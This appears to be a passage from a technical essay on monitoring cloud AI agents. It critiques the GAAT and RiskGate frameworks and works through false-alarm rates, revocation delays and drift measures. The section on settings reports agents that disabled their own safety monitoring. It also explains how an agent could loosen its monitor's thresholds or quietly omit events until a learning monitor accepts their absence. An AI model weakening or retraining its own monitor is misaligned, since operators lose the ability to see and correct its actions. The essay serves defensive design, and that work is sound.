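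Pathak and Jain don't discuss how many false alarms their alert threshold would produce. They set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the training data, so one normal sequence in 20 fell below it. At five events per trace, 10,000 events an hour make up about 2,000 traces. If these resemble the training data, about 100 would trigger an omission alert every hour with nothing missing.

Pathak and Jain also tested forged events and old events sent again, as well as omissions. The last column of the table gives the loss of availability during the attack:

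| Attack | Mode | Detected | Got through | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged events | Fail-closed | 98.7% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Forged events | Fail-open | 98.7% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Replayed events | Fail-closed | 99.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Missing events | Fail-closed | 92.3% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Missing events | Fail-open | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

GAAT detected the same share of forgeries in fail-open and fail-closed modes, but in fail-open mode it still let many of them through. Fail-closed mode, which refuses unverified operations, stopped most of these but reduced availability by 8.2%, or about five minutes of each hour under attack. That loss is worth accepting for operations on customers' personal data, and Pathak and Jain applied fail-closed mode only to such high-risk operations, which made up 18% of the total.

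The figures for missing events are harder to explain, because fail-closed mode reduced availability by 11.5% yet let through exactly as many omissions as fail-open mode. Pathak and Jain may have counted every detected omission as stopped, whether or not GAAT blocked anything. A company has little reason to accept the lost availability unless its own tests show a benefit.

Signatures accounted for much of the protection. When Pathak and Jain removed them, the share of violations that escaped rose from 0.3% to 5.7%.

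A simpler check for omissions is to number each agent's events. If event 43 follows event 41, event 42 is missing. This check needs no training and isn't affected by retries. It can't detect an event that the software never created, so it works best alongside the comparison with CloudTrail.

An event that reaches the monitor may still be of little use. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports CISA's warning that a connected log source can fail in an incident if its data is late, lacks details, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as summaries. CISA's August guidance has a checklist for these problems, which includes whether a team can detect that its own logging has degraded. Storing the original events as well as the summaries costs more, but older events can go to cheaper, slower storage.

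### Verdicts that arrive after the action

In their test without planted violations, Pathak and Jain found about 37 violations that GAAT failed to prevent. They sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Violations |
|---|---|
| The block came too late | About 15 |
| GAAT couldn't tell whether the data was personal | About 13 |
| The record of earlier agents was incomplete | About 9 |

Eight of the 37 violations had more than one cause. The list includes only violations that someone recognised in the recorded traces, so it could not include a call that left no event.

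In the late cases, the block arrived within two milliseconds of the operation's end. GAAT takes a median of 127 milliseconds to enforce a decision, so it is surprising that Pathak and Jain mention no delays longer than two milliseconds.

Faster monitoring software has limited benefit because the monitor's decisions don't take effect immediately. If an AWS credential keeps working for 30 seconds after it is revoked and the agent deletes a server every nine seconds, the agent can delete 1 + floor(30 / 9) = 4 servers after the monitor decides to stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on a May 2026 NIST workshop, reports that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services. The company may therefore have to revoke access in each service. Workshop participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than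 people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Holding requests at a gateway closes the gap but delays the requests. For deletions, a waiting period like Railway's 48 hours gives the monitor and its operators time to respond before the data is erased. During that period, the company pays for storage it no longer wants, and any data it is legally required to erase stays there longer.

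### Permitted actions that turn out to be wrong

Suppose the maintenance agent stops server 37, which runs the yearly accounts. The agent has proved its identity, the policy allows the stop, and the event is complete and on time. The monitor returns "allow", and nothing in the stream suggests a mistake.

GAAT's test covered missing consent, biased outcomes, data leaving its region and unauthorised access, each of which had a written rule. Pathak and Jain acknowledge that the prevention rate could differ for patterns outside their test. If a company's rules described 60% of the harmful actions its agents might take, a monitor that stopped 98.3% of those would stop only about 59% of the total. The real share is unknown because it depends on mistakes nobody has anticipated.

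With more context, a rule could catch some of these mistakes. The finance team's calendar could show that server 37 is needed in December, but somebody has to connect the calendar, keep it accurate and write the rule. The company could also ask each server's owner before a shutdown, though frequent questions would lead to consent fatigue. For an idle server, a better option is to notify the owner and wait a week. That costs a week's rent and doesn't require anybody to foresee the problem.

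ExecutiveGov reports that participants at the NIST workshop recommended recording the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. This could reveal that an agent had misread its instructions. It would be less useful in the case of server 37, because an agent with the wrong inventory would reach the wrong conclusion even though its reasoning was sensible.

### Harm spread over several steps

The rule "one server per maintenance task" limits how many servers each task can stop, but 100 tasks could stop all 100 servers without breaking it. A daily limit of five stops across all tasks would prevent this, but it would also block a planned shutdown of 20 servers until somebody raised the limit.

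Money transfers raise the same difficulty. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sends five transfers of $4,800 to one destination. Transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval, so none of the five needs one, although they total $24,000. The paper's software, RiskGate, has a pattern that matches three or more transfers to one destination when each is below the limit but their total reaches or exceeds it. In the example, RiskGate blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone out. The third transfer already met the conditions, and blocking it would have limited the loss to $9,600.

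A pattern like this works only if somebody knows what to look for. It may also match a customer who pays the same supplier every week, so each added pattern brings more false alarms.

To detect harm that travels with a piece of data, the monitor relies on lineage, the record of where the data came from and where it went. In about nine of GAAT's 37 failures, this record was incomplete because an agent timed out or a retry cut it short.

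Storing a label of the data's origin with the data, rather than with the call, would let a retry recover the origin. Every database and tool that the data passes through would then have to preserve the label.

### Uncertain data labels

Enforcing a rule about personal data requires identifying which data is personal. GAAT's software labels the data automatically and gives each label a confidence score. In about 13 of the 37 failures, the score was between 0.48 and 0.52, so the label was little better than chance.

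If the scores are accurate probabilities, a company can choose the threshold from the costs of the two possible errors:

block if confidence > c / (c + h)

Here c is the loss from blocking a legitimate transfer and h is the loss from letting a violation through. If a leak is nine times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the company would block all 13 borderline transfers. It would also block many transfers that are probably harmless.

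A low threshold therefore makes sense only where a leak would be serious. Early versions of GAAT had a single threshold for all data and wrongly acted on more than 6% of legitimate operations. Pathak and Jain cut this to 0.9% by setting a separate threshold for each level of risk.

A score near 0.5 shows the operator that the label is doubtful. A confident but wrong label is worse because the rule runs normally and nobody has a reason to check. Having people label a random sample of events would show how often this happens, but it would take their time and expose some customers' data to them.

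### Estimating risk from past behaviour

Some of these problems are invisible in a single action but might show up in an agent's history. Marín and Chaudhary propose estimating that hidden risk and allowing an action only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε

| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| S(x) | How well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour |
| U(x) | How far recent behaviour has drifted from normal |
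| SB(x) | Whether the system blocks some groups of people more than others |
| RG(x) | Whether several actions together form a harmful pattern |
| ε | A safety margin |

The RiskGate paper describes the inequality as a design principle. For each action, RiskGate runs separate checks instead of adding up the terms, and certain checks can block the action on their own.

To measure drift, RiskGate compares the agent's last 200 tool calls with its usual mix:

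drift = Σ p(k) × log₂(p(k) / q(k))

Here p(k) is the recent share of calls of type k and q(k) is the normal share. Suppose the maintenance agent's calls are normally 90% status checks and 10% stops. If they change to 80% and 20%, the drift is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.1), or about 0.064 bits. If the agent instead stops the wrong server every time, the shares stay at 90% and 10%, so the drift is zero.

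Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this limit. Their measure groups calls by tool and customer tier, so it doesn't register a change in who receives a transfer or how large it is. In the example with five transfers, drift was only 0.002 bits, against an alert threshold of 0.085, and only the written pattern caught them. Marín and Chaudhary hope that one check will catch what another misses, but none of them would catch server 37.

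RiskGate can also estimate risk only from the events it receives. Its "unobserved" risk is risk that no single event reveals, and a call outside the recorded path does not change any term in the estimate.

RiskGate also forecasts when an agent will cross a limit. It combines drift, bias and stability into a health index between −1 and 1, fits a straight line to the last 50 values and calculates when the line will reach zero. In a hypothetical example, an agent that screens loan applications gradually becomes biased against a minority group. After 300 applications the index is 0.760 and falling by 0.000624 per application, so RiskGate forecasts that it will reach zero after about 1,219 more applications, but the agent would cross the bias limit after 181.

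The forecast is late because the index is an average in which bias has a weight of only 0.3, so healthy scores for drift and stability keep it high. Overestimating the remaining time is dangerous in a warning, although Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative. A separate forecast for bias alone would give 0.376 / 0.00208, or about 181 applications. They suggest this improvement, which needs only three more simple calculations each time. In their example, a separate limit on the difference between groups triggers at application 300 and rescues the system.

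Their claim to prefer false alarms to missed violations doesn't match their settings either. RiskGate learns its drift threshold from rewards:

| | Violation | Legitimate action |
|---|---|---|
| RiskGate blocks | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| RiskGate allows | −1.0 | +0.5 |

RiskGate's penalty is larger for a false alarm (−2.0) than for a missed violation (−1.0). But correctly blocking a violation earns 1.5 and correctly allowing an action earns 0.5, so either error lowers the reward by 2.5 compared with the right decision. RiskGate would therefore learn to block only when a violation is more likely than not. That may suit small payments, but the threshold for blocking the deletion of a database should be far lower.

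Learning is also slow. Confirming that a payment was fraudulent can take months, and a new agent has no history to compare with. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation by Rath in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions. If each interaction involved one tool call, the latest 200 calls would still be mostly normal behaviour at that point.

The RiskGate paper reports no measured detection rate. It does assess, in theory, how well RiskGate would cover 11 documented agent failures, and rates the coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The low rating was for agents working together, because RiskGate tracks each agent separately. The framework is a useful guide to what a monitor should calculate across many actions, but a company shouldn't rely on RiskGate's forecasts without testing them.

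### Settings that the workload can change

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

An agent can weaken its own monitor without hostile intent. Teams often keep an application's monitoring settings beside its other settings, and an agent that maintains the application may have permission to edit all of them. If it loosens a threshold while tidying up, the change is authorised, and it weakens the same monitor that should flag it.

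The settings therefore need an owner outside the workload. The security team can keep the rules, thresholds, log-only switches and alert destinations in a separate account, and explicitly deny the agent's role any access to them. But application teams then have to wait for the security team whenever a legitimate new feature breaks an old rule. GAAT allows a compromise because it combines verdicts by always applying the most severe one. An application team could safely add its own rules, while only the security team could remove or relax a rule.

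A workload can also change a monitor that learns from it, without touching the monitor's settings. Pathak and Jain suggest continually updating their model of normal event sequences so that it stops misclassifying new retries. If an agent gradually stopped reporting some events, the same updates would make the model treat their absence as normal. RiskGate's automatic controller can only tighten thresholds, but Marín and Chaudhary let the separate learning component loosen them. Keeping a fixed copy of the original model for comparison and having a person approve each update would limit this risk, but would cause more false alarms while updates await approval.

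Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents on 16 October 2026. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists several recommendations on monitoring. Operators should prevent agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs, attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and assume that any model output a monitor reads may contain something designed to exploit it. Logs should have timestamps, resist tampering and be complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did.

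The agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before restarting an agent, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work. According to National Law Review, the document also describes replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. The company could replay the events from the day the maintenance agent stopped the wrong server, without sending any requests to AWS.

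The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but the practices may also apply to companies that use them. TechRadar criticises the document because it lists the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network as layers to monitor but leaves out identities and access tokens. This is a serious gap for an agent with cloud credentials, since every request it makes to the cloud depends on those identities and tokens.

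The agencies' definition also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, which they count as instructed. That distinction may help classify incidents afterwards. But when an agent starts deleting servers, a monitor usually can't tell whether planted text was the cause, and the company has to stop the agent either way.

### More alerts than people can review

Pathak and Jain estimate that a company with 50 agents can have more than 10,000 interactions between them every hour. Suppose 0.1% of 10,000 interactions, or ten, are violations. A monitor that detects 98.3% of violations, GAAT's prevention rate in its main test, raises about ten correct alerts. If it wrongly flags 0.9% of the other 9,990 interactions, it also raises about 90 false alerts. About ten of the 100 alerts are then real, even though the monitor classifies more than 99% of interactions correctly, because legitimate interactions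 outnumber violations by 999 to one.

Pathak and Jain report several false-positive rates, and they lead to very different workloads:

| Where the rate comes from | False-positive rate | False alerts per hour | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, 5% violations | 0.9% | 90 | 10% |
| Test of the escalation levels | 1.1% | 110 | 8% |
| Sensitivity test, 5% violations | 0.14% | 14 | 41% |
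| Sensitivity test, 0.1% violations | 0.00% | About 0 | Nearly 100% |

In the sensitivity test, Pathak and Jain varied the share of violations from 0.1% to 10%, and the false-positive rate rose with it from 0.00% to 0.51%. GAAT's escalation may explain the rise, since a stronger response to an agent with many violations can also affect its legitimate work. If so, the last row would be the best match for a company with few violations.

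Escalation can't explain why the rate was 0.9% in one test and 0.14% in another when both had 5% violations. The tests may have used different agents, or counted an alert alone differently from a block, but Pathak and Jain don't address the difference. The 0.00% is also based on about 10,000 operations. Even with no false positives among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%, or three false alerts an hour.

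No standard test exists to settle the matter. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage. A company should plan for the 0.9% rate until it has measured its own, because having too many reviewers does less harm than having too few.

If each alert takes five minutes to review, 100 alerts an hour require more than eight reviewers working at all times, while 24 require two. The omission alerts could add another 100 an hour. A single reviewer would have time for 12 of the first 100 and, picking at random, would find about one of the ten real violations.

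A second automatic check can reduce the number of alerts to review. Suppose it removes 90% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones. About 18 alerts an hour would remain, half of them real, but the check would discard one real violation every two hours. If an AI model does this sorting, the company should still keep the original events, because an investigator may later need an alert the model dismissed. Help Net Security reports that CISA's logging guidance treats AI output as derived data rather than an authoritative record.

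Grouping alerts by cause loses less information. If one faulty software update mislabels 60 transfers, a reviewer can handle them as one problem, as long as the group doesn't hide a real leak. Reviewers should get the remaining alerts in order of potential harm, so that a possible database deletion comes before a server that someone can simply restart.
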